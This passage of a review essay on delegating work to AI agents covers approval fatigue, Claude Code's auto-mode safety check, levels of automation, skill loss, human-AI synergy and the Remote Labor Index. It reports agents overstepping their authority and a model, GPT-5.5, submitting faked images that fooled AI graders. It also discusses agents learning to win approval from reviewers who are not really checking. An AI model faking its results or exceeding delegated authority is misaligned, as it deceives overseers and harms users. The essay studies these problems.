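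An experiment gives stronger evidence of fatigue. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful throughout. That wouldn't explain the decline, unless the testers who got through the most requests were also the hastiest.

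Too many requests can also lead people to abandon the safeguard. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automatic check. Actions that only read information go ahead, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. A separate model compares most other actions with what the user asked for and blocks those that seem dangerous and unauthorized. Claude then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval.

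This check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In an earlier test, it blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, most of which were harmless, but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its authority. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. This is the problem of open delegation again, since a request to "clean up" some files doesn't specify how many of them the agent may delete.

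Anthropic ran or commissioned these tests of its own product. Willison (2026), a software blogger, accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests. But he points to the 11 percent of dangerous commands it missed and wants more independent confirmation of its safety. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

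### Who changes the machine's authority

Claude Code's permission settings can change during a job in two ways. The system is adaptable because the user can change its authority by switching modes from a menu. It is also adaptive because the software can change its own authority, returning to manual approval after too many blocked actions.

An adaptable system leaves the person in charge of its level of autonomy, but this gives her another setting to manage, and she may never change it. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) cites a field study of software that helped people switch electricity tariffs. Half of them raised its autonomy to the middle setting, half left it at the lowest, and nobody chose the highest. An adaptive system avoids this work, but the person may lose track of what the system can do without her.

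The paper's experiment compared fixed and adaptive autonomy in a simulated office. A person and an AI agent worked on opposite sides of a counter, sorting deliveries of books and documents. Only the person could pick up documents and only the agent could pick up their labels, so they had to cooperate. Either could answer the doorbell to accept a new delivery, but the person had a limited field of view and might not see it ringing. The team earned 5 points for each book shelved or folder completed and 1 point for each piece of trash thrown away.

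Fifty people took part, ten with each kind of agent, and each played three eight-minute rounds. The agents differed in what they did when they ran into a problem or detected a more important task.

| Agent's autonomy | What it did | Messages per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stopped or carried on | 0 | 206 |
| Low | Asked what to do | 73 | 197 |
| Moderate | Suggested an action and waited | 38 | 203 |
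| High | Changed what it was doing and told the person | 5 | 211 |
| Adaptive | Used whichever of these suited the situation | 21 | 220 |

The adaptive agent followed rules based on its confidence, how much harm a failure would do, what the person seemed to be doing, which of them was better at the job, and whether she would have to change her plans. For example, it answered the doorbell without asking. It brought a label if it was fairly sure which color she needed, and otherwise suggested one or asked.

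The adaptive agent had the highest average score, but scores varied so much that none of the differences were statistically significant. Teams accepted significantly more deliveries with the high-autonomy and adaptive agents than with the other three. People also rated the adaptive agent most intelligent, although only its lead over the agent with no autonomy was significant.

The results are more informative about questions. The low-autonomy agent asked a question roughly every seven seconds, and people responded to only 27 percent of them. Many missed its messages because they were busy with their own tasks. They also disliked suggestions that they change what they were doing, even when the agent was right. One person complained that the agent asked them to answer the door when they were already on their way there.

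Authority can also vary from one action to the next, as Miller proposed. Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) tested this idea for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats in *Designing by Degree*. They began with two uniform designs. In one, the software proposed tasks and the operator chose among them. In the other, the operator set goals and the software created and carried out the tasks, so she could intervene only after they had started. Two naval experts tried both designs in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat, and neither design was clearly better throughout.

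The researchers then combined them in a mixed design. The software gathers and interprets sensor data by itself but lets the operator see the unfiltered data. It ranks possible actions and explains its reasoning. Routine maneuvers, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, go ahead unless the operator overrides them, while actions that could escalate a conflict or endanger safety need her approval. Two more experts evaluated this version, and their preferences also varied by stage of the decision. With only four experts in total, the study offers a plausible design but little evidence that it works, and van Tuijn and colleagues say they have not fully evaluated its claimed benefits.

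They also warn of mode confusion, in which the operator misunderstands who is in control. To reduce it, the screen would show which mode applies to each action, and designers could lock critical tasks so that nobody could make them automatic during a mission. But their detailed version of "human-approved" also lets the software act when a visible countdown runs out, so an escalation could count as approved because the operator was busy with another boat and didn't answer.

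### Designing around interdependence

Designers who give each action its own level of authority still have to work out what the person and machine need from each other. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) propose starting with these needs, an approach they call coactive design. Sometimes one party can't continue without the other, as when an agent needs a password. Other help is optional but useful, such as a warning that someone is running late or that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues think that support for this optional help is what separates great teams from good ones.

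The approach requires each party to be observable, predictable and directable. The traveler must be able to see what her agent is doing, anticipate what it will do next, and change its course. The agent, in turn, should be able to find out that her meeting has moved, estimate whether she will answer before a fare expires, and get her to do something only she can do, such as confirm a payment with her bank.

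Johnson and colleagues, for example, consider a computer that starts choosing an action without waiting for the person's request. This would count as a higher level on a scale of autonomy. Their analysis shows that the person loses the chance to see the options and influence the choice. A similar analysis of the trip might look like this.

| Step | What the agent needs from her | What she needs from the agent |
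|---|---|---|
| Searching | When her meeting starts and whether she needs a hotel | Good fares just outside the dates she gave |
| Choosing | How much an evening at home is worth to her | The full cost of each option and the risk of missing a connection |
| Paying | Approval and a spending limit | The price, arrival time and refund terms |
| Traveling | News that the meeting has moved | Early warning of a delay |

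### The Los Angeles trip as an intermediate system

An intermediate system could usually handle the trip while interrupting the traveler only twice. When she types "get me to Los Angeles on Monday," the agent immediately asks when she has to be there, whether she needs a hotel, and how much she is willing to spend. Only she knows these things, and Gulati and colleagues found that supplying missing information about a goal loses most of its value early in a task. Asking everything at once also spares her a series of separate questions. Her payment card enforces the spending limit even if the agent misreads her answer.

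The agent then searches without asking, and includes Sunday even though she said Monday, because looking up a fare doesn't commit her to anything. The agent also rules out connections that are too short to be safe.

The agent should interrupt her a second time when it has found options worth choosing between. Suppose the best Monday flight costs $400, the Sunday evening flight costs $200, and leaving on Sunday means an extra hotel night at $150. Leaving on Sunday then saves her only $50. The agent should let her decide because the choice depends on what she would do with Sunday evening. The screen shows the total cost, arrival time, connections and refund terms for each option. Her choice also authorizes the payment, so she doesn't have to approve the same decision twice. Three Magentic-UI users found that kind of repeated approval excessive.

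If she doesn't reply, the agent should reserve a hotel room she can cancel but not buy the flight, since she may only be eating. She could tell it beforehand to buy the Monday flight if seats are running out and she hasn't replied, so that it can treat her silence as permission.

The agent can pick the seat and the hotel itself, within her limit and any saved preferences. She can change either one later, so a mistake does little harm, and asking about both would make her more likely to skim the question about the flight. The activity record lists these choices with the deadline for canceling the room. The agent checks for new messages just before paying.

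It should always ask before making a claim on her behalf that she hasn't made herself, such as telling an airline that she is ill, because she would face the consequences of a lie.

After a few successful trips, she might let the agent buy any nonstop flight under $300 without asking. The agent could reduce its own authority, for example by asking more often when fares are changing quickly. But only she should be able to increase it, because otherwise she might first learn of the change from a charge on her card.

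This design still shows her two flights out of perhaps 400. If one of the others would have let her stop in San Diego to see her sister, she will probably never find out, because she had no reason to mention her sister to the agent.

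## What supervising a machine does to attention and skill

A system that returns decisions to a person needs someone who is paying attention and knows enough to judge what it proposes. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation tends to take away both the attention and the knowledge. She also drew examples from aircraft cockpits.

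### Bainbridge's argument

Her reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps whatever is left over, and also has to watch the machine.
2. She takes over when something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual at that moment.
3. Skill and knowledge fade without practice, and the machine now gets the practice.
4. Good decisions depend on knowing what the process is doing at the time, and someone who isn't controlling it mostly doesn't know.
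5. People cannot watch for rare faults for long.

Automation therefore leaves the operator with a job that only someone in continuous control could do well.

The third step is easiest to see in manual work. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. An expert who has only watched for months may start to overshoot too, and then she can't tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own correction. Knowledge also fades, and Bainbridge asks readers to think of a school subject they passed an exam in and never used again. She mentions a worry that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, and that their successors would never have those skills.

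On the fourth step, she notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant. Operators do not have that much time in an emergency.

The fifth step rests on experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because its decisions are better than people's, the operator has no good standard for checking them.

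Bainbridge's paper is a short argument built on other people's studies and some anecdotes, such as one about a plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. How well the argument applies also depends on the task. She thought manual takeover could work when a process can be left for several minutes while someone works out what is happening, and most travel bookings can wait that long. A traveler who has delegated every trip for a year may not know what a flight to Los Angeles should cost, and so have no reason to question a $700 fare, but if she gets suspicious, she can look up other fares. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects in a storm has much less time. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of fields that depend heavily on technology, concluded that machines had become faster and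 more reliable without removing the ironies.

### Losing track of the task

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from rules, and then made the system fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Those who had kept more control while the system was working lost much less awareness, and this result is the main experimental argument for intermediate levels of automation.

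Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive thinking. Christopher Wickens describes a similar mechanism in his part of *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013). People remember less about actions they did not come up with themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. He distinguishes this from complacency, in which people rely on the machine too much and stop looking. A reminder to check the screen might help with complacency, but a traveler could read every word of an itinerary she was given and still remember it less well than one she had put together herself.

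Intermediate automation doesn't always produce this result. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 paper *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment with 30 people in which awareness tended to be better under more automation.

### The lumberjack effect

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided the work into stages, from gathering information to acting, and counted a system as more automated if it had more authority or took over later stages. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the results. A correlation of 1 means a measure always rose with automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no trend.

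| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance on a second task at the same time | 0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Performance when the automation fails and the person takes over | −0.34 |

All of these trends were statistically significant except the one for workload. Researchers call the pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

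People's attention and skill seemed most likely to suffer when automation went from helping them analyze information to choosing what to do. On a travel site, that is the difference between sorting 400 flights by price and picking one. If this pattern is real, a designer can automate a lot of searching and comparing before the person becomes much less able to take over.

The results behind the averages vary widely. The correlation with situation awareness was −0.84 in Endsley and Kiris's experiment and 0.60 in Endsley and Kaber's. Only about half of the experiments measured what happened when people had to take over. Correlations between rankings also don't show how large a loss was, so a small but consistent delay counts as much as a severe failure.

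How much to automate depends on how often the system fails and how bad the failures are, so even a well-established trade-off would not settle the question. Suppose an agent saves the traveler an hour per trip and fails on one trip in 50. Sorting out a failure takes two hours if she has followed the booking and five if she hasn't. Not following it then adds an average of 3/50 of an hour, or under four minutes, per trip, so she should probably let the agent work unsupervised. In a reactor, where the extra delay could be catastrophic, the same calculation could favor having the operator follow what the system does.

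### Whether it holds for experts

Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of this evidence comes from students doing laboratory tasks they had just learned. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants. One tested air traffic controllers and found no significant trend on any measure. Another tested airline pilots, who performed better in routine work with more automation. The other two tested military personnel, and neither found a loss of awareness. The criticism is fair, but only the study of controllers measured performance after people had to take over, so these four experiments provide little evidence about the most worrying prediction.

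Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. In their early results, automating more of the operators' procedures improved situation awareness and did not change routine performance or workload. They published the study as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020).

In their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accept that the degree of automation (DOA) made no difference in this study. But they argue that its simulation, measures and results could not support a conclusion about the lumberjack effect. The early results did not include a figure for performance after a failure, and failing to find a trend among a limited number of experts is weak evidence that none exists.

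David Kaber, Endsley's co-author in 1999, had earlier taken a middle position. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he accepted that experiments on levels of automation had produced conflicting results and wanted more detailed models based on more realistic work, but he thought designers should keep using the existing models until something better replaced them. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone will ever collect enough data for the detailed models, and they see little use in a convenient prediction that is often wrong.

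Tao (2021) tested automated emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found good performance and lower workload at a high level of automation, but also lower situation awareness, so the nuclear setting can't explain the conflict by itself.

Differences between the operators may explain more. A student with two hours' training on a simulated task knows little about it beyond what the screen shows, whereas a licensed operator knows how the plant behaves and can often work out what the automation is doing even though she didn't choose its actions. The tasks also differ. In a laboratory, the automated task may be nearly all there is to keep track of, so someone relieved of it has no reason to keep looking. In a control room, automating one procedure could free the operator to watch the rest of the plant, which would explain why awareness improved.

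Licensed operators also practice for emergencies in simulators, a remedy Bainbridge recommended. If that practice protects them, their results support her advice and don't refute her diagnosis. An experiment could test this by giving the same simulated failure to operators who had and had not practiced recently.

The two sides may disagree less than their papers suggest. A year before the meta-analysis appeared, Wickens called the trade-offs "far from inevitable" in the article by Hancock and colleagues, and suggested that intuitive displays and training to expect the unexpected might reduce them. But someone who uses an AI agent to book travel usually hasn't had such training, so the student experiments may apply better to her than the nuclear ones.

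### Learning with an AI assistant

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show skills fading or failing to develop. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied whether using AI keeps people from developing skills. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution, while the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

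The programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI users were not significantly faster, partly because some spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to supervise an AI programmer. Those without AI had run into more errors of their own (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them.

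Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six styles.

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
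| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, close to the score of the group without AI, and took about as long. Only full delegation was clearly faster, and the people who used it learned much less. The difference seems to come more from thinking about the code than from writing it, since people who retyped the AI's code scored no better than those who pasted it.

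These groups are tiny, and people chose their own style. Programmers who ask for explanations may be more curious or more able to begin with, so the table doesn't prove that asking for explanations would help the others. The comparison between people with and without AI is stronger because Shen and Tamkin assigned them at random. But it covers about an hour with one library, Trio, which participants had no need to use again. The assistant was also an older model in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which they didn't test, to reduce learning further because agents require even less of the person.

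Other trials show that AI doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's immediate performance but harmed their later work without it, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. The same pattern in several trials makes it more believable that the way people use AI affects what they learn, although participants again chose how to use it.

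Losing a skill is different from never learning it. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked for skill loss among doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found precancerous growths called adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The drop is serious if the AI caused it, but the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the difference. The study also can't separate lost skill from a habit of looking less carefully without the AI, and a habit might be easier to reverse.

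### Agents and their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that developers and regulators rely on people to catch an agent's mistakes, but that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to catch them.

Agents may be harder to supervise than older automation for several reasons. The user has to check the agent's work for safety while doing her own job. An agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them, and its account of what it did may be wrong. Constant requests for approval tire people out. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

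Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, including approvals. Suppose an alert reviewer approves 95 percent of good plans and 20 percent of bad ones, while a tired reviewer approves 98 percent and 90 percent. The gap in approval rates between good and bad plans falls from 75 percentage points to 8. Training on the tired reviewer's approvals rewards better plans much less, and it might favor making bad plans easy to skim over improving them. Agents could then become better at getting approval from people who aren't really checking.

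The loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it. Developers can weaken it by training on other signals, such as whether a booking was correct. The evidence for lasting harm to overseers is mixed. It includes a study of brain activity during essay writing and self-reports of struggling to stay engaged. Neither measures whether months of supervising agents make someone worse at it, and Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on this. The evidence that people supervise agents badly during a single session is stronger than the evidence that they become permanently worse at it.

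They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. This difference is real, but people may still learn which actions need a careful look. They also consider the suggestion that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, and answer that nobody has shown this yet and that current laws and safety rules still depend on human overseers.

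### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy. Some are for the developers who build agents and others for the organizations that use them.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The reviewer writes down her own answer before seeing the agent's |
| Better-designed decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work, and she reviews all the changes together |
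| Monitoring the reviewer | Software tracks whether she approves faster as the work gets harder |
| Training and practice | She regularly does the task without AI |
| Limits on workload | She takes enforced breaks or rotates to other work |
| Better-designed roles | Her pay doesn't depend on how much she approves |

They did not test these remedies, and other research gives them uneven support. Writing down an answer first should keep the reviewer from anchoring on the agent's answer, but she can then anchor on her own, as some investors in Reicherts and colleagues' study did. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so companies may hesitate to sell them.

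Showing the reviewer more information is not enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when a wordy display listed an agent's actions. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that making automation's activity visible helped when the automation controlled individual components of a system, but found no such benefit when it carried out procedures. An AI agent is more like automation that carries out procedures, so a display that works well for a thermostat may not work for an agent booking a trip.

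One way to monitor reviewers is to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether the reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did in its experiment with dangerous commands. But Bainbridge advised against artificially increasing a machine's failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors might avoid this loss of trust if they are rare and reviewers learn about them afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could also use the monitoring records to judge staff performance.

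Regular practice is the oldest remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if managers found that absurd. Shen and Tamkin's quiz results are consistent with this advice, since people who had worked through their own errors were better at finding errors afterwards. But practice takes time away from the work that automation was meant to speed up, and Bainbridge thought operators of the most reliable systems might need the most practice because they so rarely intervene.

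Most of these remedies depend on an employer who can schedule breaks, separate roles and pay for training. The traveler has to set up her own safeguards. She could book one trip in five without the agent, which would keep her roughly aware of what flights cost and which connections are too tight. For the other trips, she could decide how much she is willing to pay before she looks at the agent's suggestions.

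## Whether people and AI decide better together

Checking an AI's work takes time and attention, so it matters whether doing so improves the result. Researchers measure this by comparing people who use AI either with people working alone or with whichever does better alone, the people or the AI.

A result can easily pass the first comparison and fail the second. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives the example of an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, with or without seeing an AI's prediction. The same researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of birds.

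| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI made people much better at spotting fake reviews, but the AI alone would have done better still. On the bird task, people and AI together did better than either alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy.

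The right baseline for judging a person working with AI depends on the alternatives. If the law requires a doctor to make a diagnosis, AI only has to help her diagnose better than she would alone. If a traveler could let software screen hotel reviews by itself, her involvement has to produce better results than the software would alone.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

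People working with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.64. But they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, and how much worse depended on the task and on which of the two was stronger.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
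| Creation, such as writing or making images | +0.19 |
| People stronger alone | +0.46 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 results, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need a person's ideas with routine parts that AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose which decision to use.

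They also suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are better at knowing when to ignore it. The person had the final say in more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, so people who were worse than the AI at a task could still overrule it.

Overruling the AI can do harm even if the person has fairly good judgment. In every 100 hotel reviews, the AI got 73 right and 27 wrong. Suppose a person overrules 20 percent of the wrong answers and 13 percent of the right ones. She fixes about 5 and spoils about 9, which lowers accuracy to the 69 percent found in the experiment. She can tell the AI's mistakes from its right answers better than chance would, but because there are 2.7 times as many right answers as mistakes, she would have to be more than 2.7 times as likely to overrule a mistake as a right answer to improve the result.

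Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, although many researchers had hoped it would.

Comparing a human-AI pair with whichever of the two does better alone puts the pair at a slight disadvantage. Researchers learn which one is better only after they see the scores, and luck can inflate the higher score. Someone organizing real work may have to choose without knowing which is better.

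### Newer evidence on generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were older than today's generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 26, 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

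As in 2024, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This loss looks bigger than in 2024, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments. The estimate also rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. We therefore can't tell from more than nine-tenths of the evidence whether the people should have been involved at all.

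The AI did much better than people on decision tasks, while the two were closer on creation tasks. The contrast between decisions and creation in 2024 may therefore partly reflect how far ahead the AI was, rather than something special about creative work.

Results were better by both comparisons when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This is useful new evidence because only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned subtasks in advance. But the experiments being compared also differed in other ways, and the researchers tested many patterns like this one without correcting for the number of tests. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, although they had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis.

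Agents can misread papers, so a second AI system from another company rechecked random samples of 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90 percent of the decisions based on abstracts and 83 percent of those based on full papers, and found no wrong averages or sample sizes. A bigger limitation is that the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably contains little evidence about the newest models.

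### Who should hand work to whom

If people are poor at deciding when to rely on AI, the AI could instead choose which tasks to pass to them. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested both arrangements in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), a working version of an article that appeared in 2022. They asked 449 people to classify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects by choosing from ten labels for each, and paid them 5 cents per right answer.

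Some people worked alone. Others could hand any photo to an image-recognition model, whose overall accuracy they knew, but they didn't see its answer. In the reverse arrangement, the model passed a photo to a person whenever its estimated chance of being right was below 71.7 percent, the average accuracy of people working alone. (These people actually classified every photo, and the researchers worked out afterwards which answers would have counted.)

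| Arrangement | Photos classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI could delegate to people | 87.0% |

People who could delegate to the AI did not do significantly better than people working alone, and on average would have earned more by giving the AI every photo. When the AI delegated, all but three of the 146 pairs did at least as well as the AI alone, even though the average person was worse than the AI. At least one of the two could classify about 90 percent of the photos, which was the best possible result, so the AI's simple rule for delegating achieved most of the available gain.

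A second experiment, with 453 people, examined why people delegated so badly. Everyone rated their certainty about each photo from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked, and another was advised to hand over every photo they weren't fully certain about. For a third group, the software handed over those photos automatically.

| Group | Photos delegated | Photos classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
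| Delegated as they liked | 13% | 74.8% |
| Received advice | 34% | 76.7% |
| Automatic | 34% | 77.5% |

People who received the advice largely followed it, so they weren't reluctant to use the AI. But even the automatic rule only brought them level with the AI working alone. Fügener and colleagues blame a lack of metaknowledge, the ability to judge what one knows. People's certainty fell as the photos got harder among those that most people got right, but had no clear relation to difficulty among the hard ones.

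That may not be the whole explanation. In the first group, people who kept a photo and felt fully certain were right 87 percent of the time. If the other groups had matched this and the AI had been right on 77 percent of the photos it received, their overall accuracy would have been about 84 percent. Photos that people found hard may often have been hard for the AI too, so a person who delegates well has to know the AI's weaknesses as well as her own. People may also have overstated their certainty to avoid giving up their photos to the software.

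In a third experiment, some people saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every photo, but they delegated about as often as people without this feedback and were no more accurate. In a fourth, the researchers lowered the photos' resolution, which cut the AI's accuracy from 77 to 54 percent. People working alone got 48 percent right, not far below people in the third experiment, who saw the original photos. Letting the AI delegate with the best cutoff would still have raised accuracy to about 63 percent.

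The reverse arrangement worked because the model estimated its own accuracy unusually well. Its predicted accuracy on the photos was 76.9 percent, and its actual accuracy was 77 percent. The AI agents in recent studies often guess when they should ask, so they might gain much less from the same rule. Methods for learning to defer also estimate which cases the person will get wrong.

A traveler could easily make the same mistake as the people who classified photos. If she gives her agent the trips that look complicated and books the simple ones herself, she may book a trip with a 40-minute connection because she doesn't know that the airport has a long walk between terminals. Letting the agent decide which bookings to return to her could avoid this. But as Fügener and colleagues acknowledge, people lose some control when the AI decides what reaches them.

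### How far complete delegation succeeds

People increasingly give agents whole projects, not just tasks that take seconds, such as labeling a photo. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals, most of them freelancers, had already completed. The projects include video games, product designs, architectural plans and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

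The agent receives the client's brief and the necessary files, and does the project alone. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The index is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Better models may not explain all of the rise. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes a round of tests in July in which a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for corrections until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1 percent in that round.

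A score of 41.3 percent can make delegation worthwhile even though most projects fail. Suppose a client has a $200 project with an average chance of success. She tries the agent first and hires a freelancer if its work isn't good enough. This saves her an average of $83 in fees, so the agent is worth trying if running it and checking its work cost less than that. At a score of 2.5 percent, running the agent and checking its work would have had to cost less than $5.

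She does have to recognize bad work, and another AI may fail to catch it for her. In the July tests, AI graders overstated GPT-5.5's success rate by almost three times. For one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of the result, and the only way to detect this was to open the 3D model and inspect its shape.

The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, so the agent can't ask questions and the client can't change her mind. It therefore measures complete delegation and doesn't show what a person and an agent could do together. A professional might still save several hours by starting from an agent's design that a client would reject and finishing it herself.

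Success on self-contained projects may not carry over to a particular workplace either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six met the group's standard for an employee.

### When the machine is much stronger

The more accurate an AI system is, the better a person has to be at telling its mistakes from its right answers to improve its decisions. Suppose an agent judges whether 100 flight connections are long enough and gets 95 right. The traveler reviews its answers and reverses 2 of the 5 mistakes, but also 5 of the 95 right answers. Accuracy falls to 92 percent, even though she is almost eight times as likely to reverse a mistake as a right answer. To raise accuracy above 95 percent, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a mistake.

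But accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose each of her 5 wrong reversals put her on a longer route that cost an extra $60, or $300 in all, and each of the 2 mistakes she caught would have made her miss a meeting worth $1,000. Her review would then have lowered accuracy but saved a net $1,700.

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, argue for keeping people involved in high-risk work even when AI is better on average, since they may prevent rare but very harmful errors. The argument depends on people catching those particular errors. If the traveler had caught 2 harmless mistakes instead, her review would have made things worse by both measures. The experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed thought more serious failures were harder to notice, and a person who has lost skill through supervising may miss even more of them.

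A person's involvement can also serve purposes other than reducing errors. Afroogh and colleagues mention patients who value a doctor's or nurse's support even when AI could diagnose them at least as accurately, and parents who would rather read a bedtime story themselves than leave it to a machine. If flight bookings were scored by price, a traveler's choice to pay $90 more to stop in San Diego and see her sister would count as a mistake. Most experiments also end too soon to show whether making decisions themselves keeps people able to do so.

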